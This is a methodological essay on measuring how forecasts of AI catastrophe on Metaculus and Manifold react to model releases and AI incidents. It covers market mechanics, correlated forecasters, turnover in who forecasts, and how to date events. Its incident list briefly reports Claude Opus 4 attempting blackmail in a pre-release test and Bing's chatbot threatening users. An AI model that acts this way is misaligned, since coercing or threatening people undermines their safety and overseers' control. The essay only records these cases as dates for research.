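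The cost is proportional to √k, so with √k = 100 the same doubling takes only about 10 mana.

The real formula is slightly more complicated. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, yes-or-no markets created after 15 March 2022 keep a *weighted* geometric mean constant, with the weights set by the probability that the creator chose at the start. If w is that opening probability, the rules become

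y^w × n^(1−w) = constant

price = wn / (wn + (1 − w)y)

A pool with equal numbers of YES and NO shares then starts at a price of w instead of 50%. If a market opens at 5% with 100 mana in the pool (the standard creation fee when Manifold wrote the guide), moving the price to 10% takes about 4 mana, and moving it back to 5% takes about 51. The asymmetry is as large as before, but the amounts are now very small.

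Users can add liquidity by putting more mana into the pool, so that each bet moves the price less. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a post by a Manifold user, describes how the program then adjusts w to avoid wasting any of the added mana. The price history doesn't show this change, but a 100-mana bet will now move the price less than it would have before. If somebody adds liquidity when a market becomes popular, perhaps because of an incident, prices will look steadier just when more people are betting.

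Limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a stated price, also hold prices in place. If someone has offered to buy 1,000 NO shares whenever the YES price reaches 7%, a trader pushing the price from 5% to 10% must first fill that order, which costs 70 mana. This raises the total cost from 104 mana to 174, and a trader with only 100 mana cannot move the price past 7%. Whoever placed the order may have done so months ago and forgotten about it, in which case the steady price reflects an opinion from before the event.

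### Going back to the individual forecasts

The most direct remedy is to look at the individual forecasts or bets instead of the displayed figure. On Manifold, a researcher can count how many people traded in an event window and how much each spent. A rise from 5% to 10% that came from twenty accounts is much better evidence of a change of opinion than the same rise from one. Averaging the price over several days before and after the event is also sensible, because a bet that somebody reverses the next morning then has little effect on the result.

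In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) offer a method for finding when Metaculus forecasts changed. They built it to produce better forecasts, but suggest it could also measure how events affect opinion. It goes through the forecasts in the order they arrived and, at each point, calculates the probability that those before and after came from two different distributions.

In a simplified version, forecasts fall into two bins, low and high, and every split between the bins is equally plausible before any data arrive. If three low forecasts are followed by three high ones, the probability of that exact sequence is 1/140 if a single distribution produced all six. If one distribution produced the first three and another produced the last three, the probability is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, which is almost nine times higher. If the same forecasts instead alternate between low and high, starting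 with low, the probability is still 1/140 with a single distribution but only 1/144 with a change in the middle, so a change explains the sequence no better than no change. The two sequences have the same median and differ only in their order.

The full method uses five bins and starts from an assumption that opinion changes about once in every ten forecasts. Hassoun and colleagues tried it on 650 Metaculus questions, which had been open for 145 days and received 893 forecasts on average. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is as accurate as the plain median of all forecasts and 1 is perfect. Their weighted median scored 0.06. Using only the latest 20% of forecasts scored −0.14, and discounting older forecasts at a steady rate scored −0.21. Discarding old forecasts when nothing has happened mostly adds noise. (The comparison did not include Metaculus' own weights, which fall off more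 gently than the steady discount.)

One example from Hassoun and colleagues is close to an event study. On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, their method detected a probable change of opinion during a flurry of forecasts in early August 2017, when the Trump campaign handed documents about suspected Russian collusion to a Senate committee. They call the handover a plausible explanation for the change but don't claim that the data can establish it.

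The method would need changes to work on catastrophe questions. Its five bins are each 20 percentage points wide, so it can't detect a shift from 1% to 7%, which stays inside the bottom bin. Narrower bins at the low end, with boundaries at perhaps 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 25%, would fix that. The shortage of forecasts is a harder problem. At 2.6 newcomers a fortnight, ten forecasts take more than a month to arrive, so the method can date a change only to within several weeks.

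Hassoun and colleagues also could not follow individual forecasters over time, because their data didn't identify who made each forecast. In an event study, new forecasters with different views would then look the same as old forecasters who had changed their minds. The cleanest measure would compare each person's last forecast before the event with their first forecast after it. Its weakness is that people who return to update are probably those whose opinions changed the most.

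Researchers who have only summary figures can compare the weighted and unweighted medians. When the weighted median moves after an event and the unweighted one doesn't, a few recent forecasts are responsible. The researcher then has to wait for more forecasts to tell whether these are early signs of a real change or just the views of a few new, pessimistic forecasters.

### When hardly anyone has forecast

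If the probability doesn't change after an event, forecasters may have reconsidered the question and kept their opinion, or nobody may have looked at it. Only the first is evidence that the event had no effect. An event study should therefore test whether the number of forecasts or bets rises after an event, as well as whether the probability changes. Forty new forecasts and an unchanged median suggest that the event did not alter the typical forecast, though individual forecasters may have moved in opposite directions. If there are no new forecasts, the period after the event is closer to missing data.

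Forecasters may update for reasons other than a change of opinion. Metaculus emails users shortly before it automatically withdraws a forecast, and everyone who forecast in a question's first week gets that email at about the same time. By default, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime. On will_aldred's question that is just under 14 months, so the first forecasts would expire in mid-September 2025 under the default setting. The reminders alone could cause a burst of updates that month.

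A stricter approach is to drop event windows with too few updates. Metaculus' rule of thumb is that about √N forecasters have to forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially, so √N is a natural minimum. This is hard to meet, since 142 forecasters would require 12 updates and a typical fortnight on will_aldred's question brings fewer than three newcomers. The rule also introduces a bias, because frightened people are more likely to come back and update. Dropping the quiet windows would therefore remove many of the events that left forecasters unmoved and make the average reaction look too large. The study should apply the same minimum to placebo dates and report how many windows of each kind it removed.

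Longer windows give slow forecasters time to return, but they also include other news. A two-month window around one model release will often contain another release or an incident.

Economists have faced a similar problem with small companies whose shares can go days without a trade. If the market rises on Monday and nobody trades the share until Tuesday, its price appears to react a day late, and a comparison of same-day movements understates how closely the two are linked. Myron Scholes and Joseph Williams proposed a correction in 1977. They measure how strongly the share's return responds to the market's return on the previous day, the same day and the next day, and combine the three slopes:

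β = (β₋₁ + β₀ + β₊₁) / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the market's returns on consecutive days. The division avoids counting the same market movement more than once. Elroy Dimson's 1979 version puts all the earlier and later market returns into a single regression and adds up the coefficients.

For catastrophe questions, a busy arrival question could take the place of the market. Suppose that when forecasts on the arrival question move by one unit, those on a catastrophe question move by 0.1 in the same week, 0.2 the next week and 0.1 the week after. The total response is 0.4, so comparing only same-week changes would miss three quarters of it.

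The same idea works for the events themselves. With weekly data, a researcher can estimate

change in week t = a + c₀E(t) + c₁E(t−1) + … + c₅E(t−5) + error

where E(t) is 1 in a week with an event and 0 otherwise. The sum c₀ + … + c₅ is the total reaction over six weeks. Adding a term for the week *before* the event would catch rumors and leaks. The price is precision. If each weekly coefficient has the same standard error and the errors are independent, the standard error of the sum is √6, or about 2.4, times as large. Events less than six weeks apart also overlap, and there have been many of those.

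These corrections work less well for forecasts, because they were designed for shares that people trade at more or less random times, whereas forecasts arrive in bursts, often because of news. Lagged terms also work only if forecasters eventually return to update their forecasts, and some never will on a question about 2100.

### What researchers can download

Metaculus (2023) launched an API, a service that lets programs request data directly, with aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. The examples in Metaculus's documentation for the current version use an access token tied to an account. The documentation describes a full history of each question's community prediction and the total numbers of forecasters and forecasts. This history is enough to plot the community prediction around any date since a question opened, but the documented fields don't include other people's individual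 forecasts. Hassoun and colleagues got their anonymous forecasts from Metaculus itself, so it is worth asking Metaculus for them.

The API can also sort questions by how much the community prediction moved in the past week. This is a bad way to choose a sample because it leaves out the questions that didn't move.

Metaculus rebuilt its site in the autumn of 2024, and programs written for the older API need revision. *Updates to Metaculus API*, by christian, lists the changes. The community prediction is now called "recency_weighted", and Metaculus removed several old fields, including the earlier versions of the weighted and unweighted figures. Files saved before and after the change may therefore hold different aggregates.

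Manifold's API returns individual bets with the time, account, amount, and price before and after, so anyone can tell whether one trader or twenty moved a market. This detail is useful because a few mana can be enough to move a price there. Metaculus, the other main site, has longer-running catastrophe questions, but its public history consists of medians. Polymarket and Kalshi also publish price and trade histories, but they have few catastrophe contracts.

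## Forecasters who think alike and forecasters who come and go

An event study of a catastrophe question can be misleading even if the question has many forecasters. If a hundred forecasters read the same essays and see the same displayed probability, their forecasts may contain little more information than those of five independent forecasters. If different people forecast after an event than before it, the displayed probability can change even if nobody has changed their mind.

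### How many forecasters a crowd is worth

Suppose every forecaster's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. Averaging n forecasts then leaves an error with variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the forecasters were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally precise:

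n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

will_aldred's question about extinction after AGI had 142 forecasters in October 2025. With ρ = 0.2, they count as 142/29.2, or about five. Recruiting more people barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Forecasters | Worth, if ρ = 0.05 | Worth, if ρ = 0.2 | Worth, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 41 | 13.7 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 142 | 17.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
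| 1,700 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives bounds of this kind and shows that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. At ρ = 0.2, the 142nd forecaster adds about a thousandth as much information as an independent one would.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of ρ for catastrophe questions, so 0.2 is only an illustration. For an event study, ρ should be the correlation between forecasters' *revisions*, because a constant shared error cancels out when earlier forecasts are subtracted from later ones. Suppose individual forecasts change with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in an ordinary two-week period. If the 142 forecasters were independent, their average change would have a standard error of 0.25 points, and a 1-point rise after an incident would look like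 overwhelming evidence of an effect. With ρ = 0.2, the standard error is 1.4 points, and a 1-point rise is within ordinary variation.

A study avoids the mistake of treating each forecaster as a separate observation if it estimates normal movement from the question's own past, because past fortnights already contain the shared swings. But even with a good estimate of normal movement, the researcher can't tell which piece of news the crowd reacted to. If a widely read essay came out in the same week as the incident, all 142 people may have been responding to the essay.

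### Why ten questions are not ten tests

The same arithmetic applies to questions. The catastrophe questions share many forecasters, and someone who becomes more worried about AI will probably raise several forecasts at once. If the changes on ten questions have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, the ten questions count as 10/7.3, or about 1.4, separate tests.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) collected about 600,000 hourly prices during an experiment on Manifold. Their sample size was 817, the number of markets, because they assigned each market a treatment at random and prices from the same market depend on each other.

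The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors. An ordinary standard error comes from squaring each observation's unexplained movement and adding up the squares. A clustered one comes from adding up the movements within each group first, then squaring each group's total and adding up those squares. If ten questions all rise one point more than expected in the same week, the ordinary method gives 10 × 1² = 10, while clustering by date gives (10 × 1)² = 100. The clustered standard error is therefore √10, or about 3.2, times as large.

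A researcher with individual forecasts should cluster by date, because everybody sees the same news, and also by forecaster, because the same person turns up on several questions and after several events. The combined variance is

V = V(date) + V(forecaster) − V(date and forecaster)

The last term groups only the forecasts that one person made around one date, which the other two terms would otherwise count twice.

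Clustering by date is unreliable when there are few dates, and a dozen incidents give at most a dozen. It is then simpler to average the movements of the ten questions for each event and treat each average as one observation.

### What the forecasters have in common

Metaculus lists effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, among its main subjects. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of the site's two founders, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) that many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, where Yudkowsky publishes much of his work. A debate there between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had moved the forecast on the relevant Metaculus question by a few percent.

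Alexander belongs to this community and is well placed to notice the overlap, but he didn't count it. The median on Metaculus' extinction questions is around 1% or 2%, so the overlap doesn't make the crowd alarmist. The problem is that so many forecasters read the same things. Metaculus adds to this by showing related news articles next to questions and, on questions with long comment threads, a GPT-4 summary of the arguments.

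Forecasters can also copy each other by following the community prediction. Metaculus hides it when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones, but most users can see it after that. Short-run Metaculus questions show little sign of herding. Copying should pull forecasts together, but they stay about as spread out as more people join. Herding may be worse on questions about 2100, because forecasters have almost nothing else to check their guesses against and won't find out for decades whether a copied guess was wrong.

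The evidence from Manifold is stronger because it comes from an experiment. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned markets to three groups. They placed bets that raised the price by five points in one group, lowered it by five points in another, and left the third alone. Prices moved part of the way back, fastest in the first week, but the effect of the bets was still visible after 60 days. A smaller follow-up on markets with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results. One explanation is that traders learn from the price, so those who see 45% where they expected 40% assume that someone else has information they lack. Another is that nobody traded on quiet markets to correct the price. Markets with more traders and more comments recovered better, which is consistent with both explanations.

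A frightened trader who pushes up a price after an incident could have the same lasting effect by accident.

### Bots

By 2026 many of the forecasters were bots. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus' own tests and other research, describes a continuous ranking of AI models on most of the site's open questions and reports that the bots are nearly as accurate as the community prediction. They have little direct effect on the displayed community prediction, because Metaculus excludes them by default. A researcher can request a version that includes them and compare the two.

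Bots can still influence the community prediction through the people who consult them. In July 2026, Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040, for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One gave 7%, after five minutes and $8 of computing, and the other gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%. If forecasters increasingly start from answers like these, ρ will rise even if the forecasters never talk to each other. The systems' agreement looks less close at low probabilities. They gave 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty to slow AI, and a 1.2-point gap would be most of the forecast on an extinction question.

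Model releases complicate these event studies because AI forecasting systems run on the same models that laboratories release. When a new model comes out, a system's builders can switch to it, and the switch itself may change the forecasts, regardless of what the release means for the danger from AI. This shouldn't matter much for 2023, but it could for late 2025.

Manifold permits trading bots, and their bets move prices. In a dispute over bots on sports questions, a Manifold user argued that 20 bets by ten people would do more for a market than 80 bets by one bot. Bots are another reason for an event study to count accounts instead of bets, and the two counts can differ greatly. According to Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?*, about 1 in 200 Polymarket accounts trade around the clock and place more than six in ten of all trades. There is no comparable count for Manifold's catastrophe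 markets. Bots probably trade less there, since a sports bet pays within days and an extinction bet may never pay.

### April 2022

On 12 April 2022, Leong (2022) pointed out in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that a Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general" AI had moved six years closer, to 2036. The term means a single system that can pass a set of tests such as a Turing test and a university entrance exam. Within a week the forecast had moved to 2033.

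Leong attributed the change to recent papers, and Alexander listed DALL-E 2, an image generator; PaLM, a language model; and Chinchilla, whose results suggested that laboratories had been training their models inefficiently. But Alexander found the size of the drop strange, because he could think of four or five equally exciting advances in the previous ten years. Yudkowsky had also just published a despairing essay on LessWrong, and Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which people in a small group take each other's alarm as evidence.

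One commenter on Leong's post counted about 60 new forecasters in a few days, an increase of roughly 20%, and suspected that hype and panic had drawn them in. The commenter admitted that they might equally be responding thoughtfully to the papers. Another, Basil Halperin, said the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 over the past month, and asked whether existing forecasters had changed their dates or new ones had arrived with earlier dates. Eight days later, a commenter on *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* gave the same warning about newcomers.

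Adding a fifth more people could move a median by years because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. If the formula was the same in 2022, and the newest 60 of the 354 forecasts all came from newcomers, then those newcomers made up 17% of the crowd but had 83% of the weight. If 60 earlier forecasters revised during the same days, the newcomers would still have had about half of the weight.

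The date did not drift back after the excitement passed. *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) recorded it as 30 October 2027 by 9 December. This is evidence against a passing panic, but it doesn't settle Halperin's question, because newcomers with early dates could have stayed. I think some forecasters likely did revise their dates, since another commenter on Leong's post thought AI had already almost solved the tasks in the question, which made new models directly relevant to it. The public totals can't show how much of the shift came from forecasters changing their minds.

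### Splitting a shift into its parts

With individual forecasts, the split is easy to calculate. Call the people who forecast both before and after the event stayers. Their average is S₀ before and S₁ after. Newcomers have an average of N and make up a share a of the later crowd. If M₀ and M₁ are the averages of everybody before and after, then

M₁ − M₀ = (1 − a)(S₁ − S₀) + a(N − S₀) + (S₀ − M₀)

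The terms on the right are the effects of revisions, arrivals and departures.

Suppose 120 people have forecasts on a catastrophe question, averaging 3.5%. After an incident, 20 of them, who averaged 1%, let their forecasts expire. The other 100 go from an average of 4% to 5%. Another 25 people join and average 14%. The new average is 6.8%, nearly double the old one, and the rise of 3.3 points splits like this:

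| Source of the change | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers revised | 0.8 × (5 − 4) | 0.8 |
| Newcomers arrived | 0.2 × (14 − 4) | 2.0 |
| Others left | 4 − 3.5 | 0.5 |

Only a quarter of the rise comes from people who demonstrably changed their minds. A median can't be divided this neatly, but the researcher can recompute it in steps, first updating only the stayers' forecasts and then adding the newcomers'. Repeating the steps in the opposite order shows how much the order matters.

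The newcomers' two points may partly reflect real changes of mind. Some of the 25 may have thought the chance was 2% until the incident frightened them into joining, but they left no record of that earlier view. Many people who are new to one question have used the site for years, however, and their older forecasts on similar questions may show whether they were already worried.

### Following the same people

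Pollsters have had this problem on a larger scale. Before Barack Obama and Mitt Romney debated on 3 October 2012, Obama led by 51% to 42% in a Pew poll. In Pew's next poll, a few days after the debate, they were tied. But the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 had also fallen, from 47% to 42%, which suggests that Pew had reached a different mix of people.

Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, tested this with repeated surveys of Xbox users. When they adjusted each day's sample for age, sex, race, education and state, Obama's support fell by six points in the four days after the debate. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and 2008 vote, it fell by only two or three. They estimated that 0.5% of people had switched from Obama to Romney. In the two weeks after the debate, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to take part.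 On a forecasting site the bias probably runs the other way, since an alarming event is more likely to attract worried people than to deter them.

The cleanest design for a forecasting site is a fixed panel. Before looking at any movement, the researcher lists everyone who had a live forecast on the question a month before the event and follows only those accounts. Panel members who forecast on other questions after the event but left this one alone can count as unchanged, since they could have revised. Including them reduces the bias from counting only people who changed their forecasts. Metaculus lets approved users recompute a question's figure from chosen accounts, and *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* used a similar recalculation to compare the most accurate forecasters with the rest. On Manifold, anyone can make this calculation from the public record of bets.

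A fixed panel keeps the most engaged users and loses the rest, but it can still measure a change correctly if its members react as other people do. The Xbox sample was 93% male, and two thirds of it was under 30. Yet Obama's lowest point was 50% in that sample, close to the 51% in a RAND panel. RAND paid the panel's 3,666 members to answer every week, and about 80% did. In a reply to critics on Good Authority, a political science site, the researchers said that a separate panel run by CBS News and YouGov had given similar results. They also accepted that large, real swings happen in other settings.

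I would be more cautious with AI. Someone who reads about AI every day may have expected an incident that shocks a casual user. The researcher can check for this by splitting the panel by how often its members forecast *before* the event. If the occasional forecasters changed their forecasts about as much as the frequent ones, the result probably extends to people outside the panel. If only the occasional ones did, the panel understates the reaction. Drawing a new panel before each event also helps, since one chosen in January 2023 would have shrunk badly by 2025 and would contain nobody who joined in between.

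When too few people stay for a panel, researchers can reweight the crowd instead. Suppose last year's forecasts show that 70% of the crowd before an incident was unworried, with an average forecast of 2%, and 30% was worried, with an average of 15%. The overall average is 5.9%. If the incident draws in worried people until the groups are equal in size, the overall average rises to 8.5%, even though the average within each group stays the same. Restoring the 70:30 weights brings it back to 5.9%. The groups have to be based on forecasts made before the event, or the adjustment will remove real changes of opinion as well as the effect of who joined.

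Reweighting corrects for who takes part only to the extent that the groups capture what makes people take part. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (Metrick and Wang, 2026) found that a large American survey understated the Republican vote by 16 to 18 points, even after adjusting for demographics and how each district had voted before. Using the previous election's result to adjust the survey could correct much of this error. The paper also cites Chooi's finding that, because Trump voters were less likely to take part, the 2024 survey was only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22 people per state, however many people it had reached. Catastrophe questions have no past results that could be used for a similar correction.

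A researcher without access to individual forecasts can check forecaster counts and compare sites. Metaculus' public history gives the number of forecasters behind each figure, so a jump in the count signals a possible change in who was forecasting. A similar question on Manifold shows whether other people's forecasts moved too. Sarma and colleagues find the shift toward earlier arrival dates more credible because surveys, markets and models based on computing power all show it, though they note that these methods share serious limitations. Metaculus and Manifold are less independent of each other than those methods are. One essay can send worried readers to both sites, and Rasooly and Rozzi found prices harder to distort when another site had the same question, presumably because traders look at it. Even two Manifold markets on the same event may attract traders with different beliefs, as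 the gap between Yudkowsky's and Randall's suggests. The comparison is therefore more useful for casting doubt on an apparent reaction than for confirming it. If Metaculus jumps while a busy Manifold market with nearly the same wording stays flat, a change in who was forecasting becomes a leading explanation.

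## Dating incidents and model releases

One Metaculus extinction question rose from 1% to 7% in the same winter that Google announced Gemini 2.0, OpenAI presented test results for its o3 model, and DeepSeek released R1. Any of the three could plausibly explain the rise. To avoid picking an explanation afterwards, researchers should write down the event dates, and the rules for choosing them, before looking at any price history.

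Campos Martins, in *Measuring AI Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, starts with shocks that hit the AI industry alone, then matches them to acquisitions, new products, new versions and regulations. Doing the same with forecasts would be circular, because a date chosen for its jump can't then show that forecasts jump on such dates. Share prices could still help to find events that a list has missed.

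### The release list

Andrews and Farboodi have already compiled a list of 30 model release dates. They chose the dates to study bond yields, so they can't have picked them to suit a result about catastrophe forecasts.

The list of model releases covers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These four were chosen using Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Each had a model in the top ten in more than 60% of the snapshots examined, against 36% for Meta, the next highest. The list includes the major updates to each laboratory's main series, dated from its own website where possible.

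| Period | Releases |
|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT model (30 Nov) |
| 2023 | Bard (6 Feb), GPT-4 and Claude 1 (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Grok 1 (3 Nov), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov), Gemini 1.0 Nano (6 Dec) |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 Feb), Claude 3 (4 Mar), GPT-4o (13 May), Grok 1.5 (15 May), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun), Grok 2 (13 Aug), o1-preview (12 Sep) |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (30 Jan), o3-mini (31 Jan), Grok 3 (17 Feb), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), Gemini 2.5 (25 Mar), GPT-4.1 (14 Apr), Claude 4 (22 May) |
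| Jul–Dec 2025 | Grok 4 (9 Jul), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), GPT-5 (7 Aug), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), Grok 4.1 (17 Nov), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) |

Two of the dates are slightly uncertain. Anthropic's post about Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated 21 June, and xAI's post about Grok 3 came two days after the launch livestream. A difference of a day or two hardly matters because Metaculus forecasts adjust slowly.

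The gap between announcing a model and letting people use it matters more. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 but didn't open it to the public until 21 March. The list dates Gemini 2.0 Flash seven weeks after Google announced it and offered an experimental version. It omits the full o3 model, although OpenAI presented that model's results on 20 December 2024. The list therefore has no entry between 12 September 2024 and 30 January 2025, and a placebo date from that December would fall in one of the busiest months of the period.

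Borrowing a list limits the researcher's freedom to choose dates, and correcting it by hand would bring that freedom back. It is better to leave the 30 dates alone and draw up a second, longer list in advance. This list could start with the same 30 dates and add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek from Andrews and Farboodi, including R1 on 20 January 2025, for a total of 44. The researcher could also add any announcement made more than a week before the model's release, and then report results for both lists.

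Andrews and Farboodi label each release as good or bad news based on how a Metaculus forecast moved around it, so these labels can't be part of a list made in advance.

### Finding incidents and setting a threshold

There is no comparable list of incidents, and the public databases contain far too many. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three of these databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, or more than two a day. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 on what an AI incident is, so there is no standard definition to narrow them down.

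The AI Incident Database is a public archive maintained by human editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out its rules, which require a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm or nearly did. The harm can be small, such as an unjustified account suspension. By default, the rules exclude errors that stay inside testing. This would rule out a laboratory's report that its model tried to blackmail someone in an experiment, though such events may be the most relevant to forecasts about losing control of AI.

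The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with a separate category for "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and identify between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards a day. The OECD changed the method in November 2024 and later relabeled older entries. The monitor gathers articles for four days after an event, and later coverage of the same event may become a separate entry, so a week with many entries did not necessarily have many new incidents or hazards.

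Laboratories' own disclosures have to be a third source. These include the test reports released with new models and reports on how criminals and governments have misused the models.

The threshold for including an incident can depend on severity or on news coverage. MIT publishes severity ratings for the entries in the AI Incident Database. A language model assigns these ratings across ten categories of harm. A severity threshold would suit a study of how dangerous AI has become better than a study of forecasts, because it would include fatal car crashes that few forecasters heard about and exclude chatbots that alarmed millions of people without injuring anyone.

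Dating incidents by their news coverage is the better choice here, because forecasters can respond only to what they have heard. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built from news favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English. This bias is a serious problem when measuring harm, but it matters much less in this kind of study because the forecasters mostly read the same news.

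Requiring at least 20 news reports in the AI Incident Database would be a strict threshold. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives totals of over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. The count for an incident depends partly on how many articles the editors added, so it would be fairer to count coverage from a list of large news outlets, fixed in advance. With either method, only coverage from the first few days should count, because a story that keeps growing for weeks may be growing because of the same alarm that moved the forecasts.

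### The day it happened or the day it became known

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to date an incident by the harmful event. The first public report is their fifth choice, after the start of the harm, the earliest event in a series, and the date of a lawsuit or investigation. This order makes sense for a historical archive, but forecasters can't respond to an incident before it becomes public.

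For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the database date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of them it was at least 485 days later. The database date is therefore an unreliable guide to when the harm began or was first reported, and the researcher has to look up the earliest report.

Anthropic detected a spying campaign in mid-September 2025 but did not disclose it until 13 November. The company said that hackers, whom it believed to be backed by the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to carry out most of the campaign. An event window around the September date would miss forecasters' reaction to the news because the campaign was not yet public.

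The July 2025 Grok episode has several possible dates, even though it happened in public. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI told its chatbot over the 4 July weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) dates the episode to 6 July, when newspapers picked up remarks about Hollywood's Jewish executives. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146*, which lists 34 reports, dates it to 8 July, when Grok began praising Hitler. The 8 July date is the better choice because most of the coverage began then, but the baseline forecast should come from before 6 July.

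### A short incident list

The table gives a starting list with the date each incident became public.

| Incident | When it happened | Became public | Nearest release on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatens users and declares love to a journalist | Early to mid-February 2023 | 16 Feb 2023 | Bard, 10 days earlier |
| Grok brings up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated answers | 14 May 2025 | 14 May 2025 | Claude 4, 8 days later |
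| Claude Opus 4 attempts blackmail in a test | Before release | 22 May 2025 | Claude 4, the same day |
| Grok posts antisemitic messages and praises Hitler | 6–8 July 2025 | 8 Jul 2025 | Grok 4, the next day |
| Hackers use Claude for espionage | Detected mid-September 2025 | 13 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1, the day before |

The date for Bing is the day the *New York Times* published the transcript, though users had already been posting strange replies from the chatbot for days. The list includes the first Grok episode because its 22 reports in the AI Incident Database would pass the threshold of 20.

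The cases listed here are well known, and people may remember them because they were frightening. A proper study would apply the rule to every entry from 2023 to 2025 and include every incident it selects, even those now forgotten.

Public warnings need a separate list because forecasters learn from them how worried other people are, not that something has gone wrong or that an AI system has done something new. The two main cases are the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023 but reached most newspapers on 29 March. The extinction statement came out on 30 May 2023.

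### How often the lists collide

All five incidents fell within ten days of a release on the list. Three of them were within a day of one, and in two of those cases this was more than bad luck. Anthropic published the blackmail finding in the test report for the model it was releasing, and xAI changed Grok's behavior days before launching Grok 4. The espionage disclosure came a day after GPT-5.1, four days before Grok 4.1 and five days before Gemini 3 Pro. (Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, which isn't on the list.)

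Crowding explains much of the rest. An event window of 15 trading days on each side of a release covers 31 trading days. In 2025 there were 16 release dates, so the windows add up to

16 × 31 = 496

days, in a year with only about 250 trading days. The average trading day was in about two windows at once. Only about nine were in none, most of them around the start of September and the start of January. A placebo date in 2025 is therefore almost always close to a real release.

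Shortening the windows to seven calendar days on each side helps a good deal, because it leaves 196 of the 365 days in 2025 outside every window. The usual advice in other fields is also to keep windows short and watch for confounding events, and *Event Studies* traces this advice to a 1997 review by McWilliams and Siegel. But short windows would miss the slow updates on Metaculus.

A regression can divide a forecast's movement between events whose windows overlap, but not between events that always occur together, such as a model's release and the publication of its test report.

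### Cases that can still separate the hypotheses

The blackmail finding was announced with the model release, so timing can't show which of the two caused a change in forecasts. The only other evidence would be a catastrophe forecast that moved while arrival forecasts stayed flat, and even that could reflect other safety news in the same announcement.

The July Grok posts appeared about a day before Grok 4 was released. A researcher could in principle isolate any Manifold bets made in that interval. But according to the AI Incident Database, the *Financial Times* had already reported that the model was due the next day, so some of those traders may have been responding to the expected release. The espionage case became public the day after GPT-5.1 was released and four days before Grok 4.1.

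No listed release falls within a week of the Bing incident, but Microsoft confirmed on 14 March that the chatbot had already been running on GPT-4. People who were impressed or frightened by it in February were reacting to OpenAI's next model a month before its release, so an increase in the forecasts could support either hypothesis. The May 2025 Grok episode came a full week before the release of Claude 4 and probably taught forecasters little about what AI could do. It is therefore the best incident on the list for this purpose, although it was also one of the least alarming.

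The release hypothesis is much easier to test separately than the incident hypothesis. None of the five listed incidents happened in 2024, so seven releases that year had no listed incident near their dates. Claude 2, released in July 2023, was also far from any of them. The effect of Claude 2.1 is harder to isolate than it looks, because it came out during the week when OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Researchers studying this period could find convincing evidence of a release effect and still learn little about the effect of incidents.

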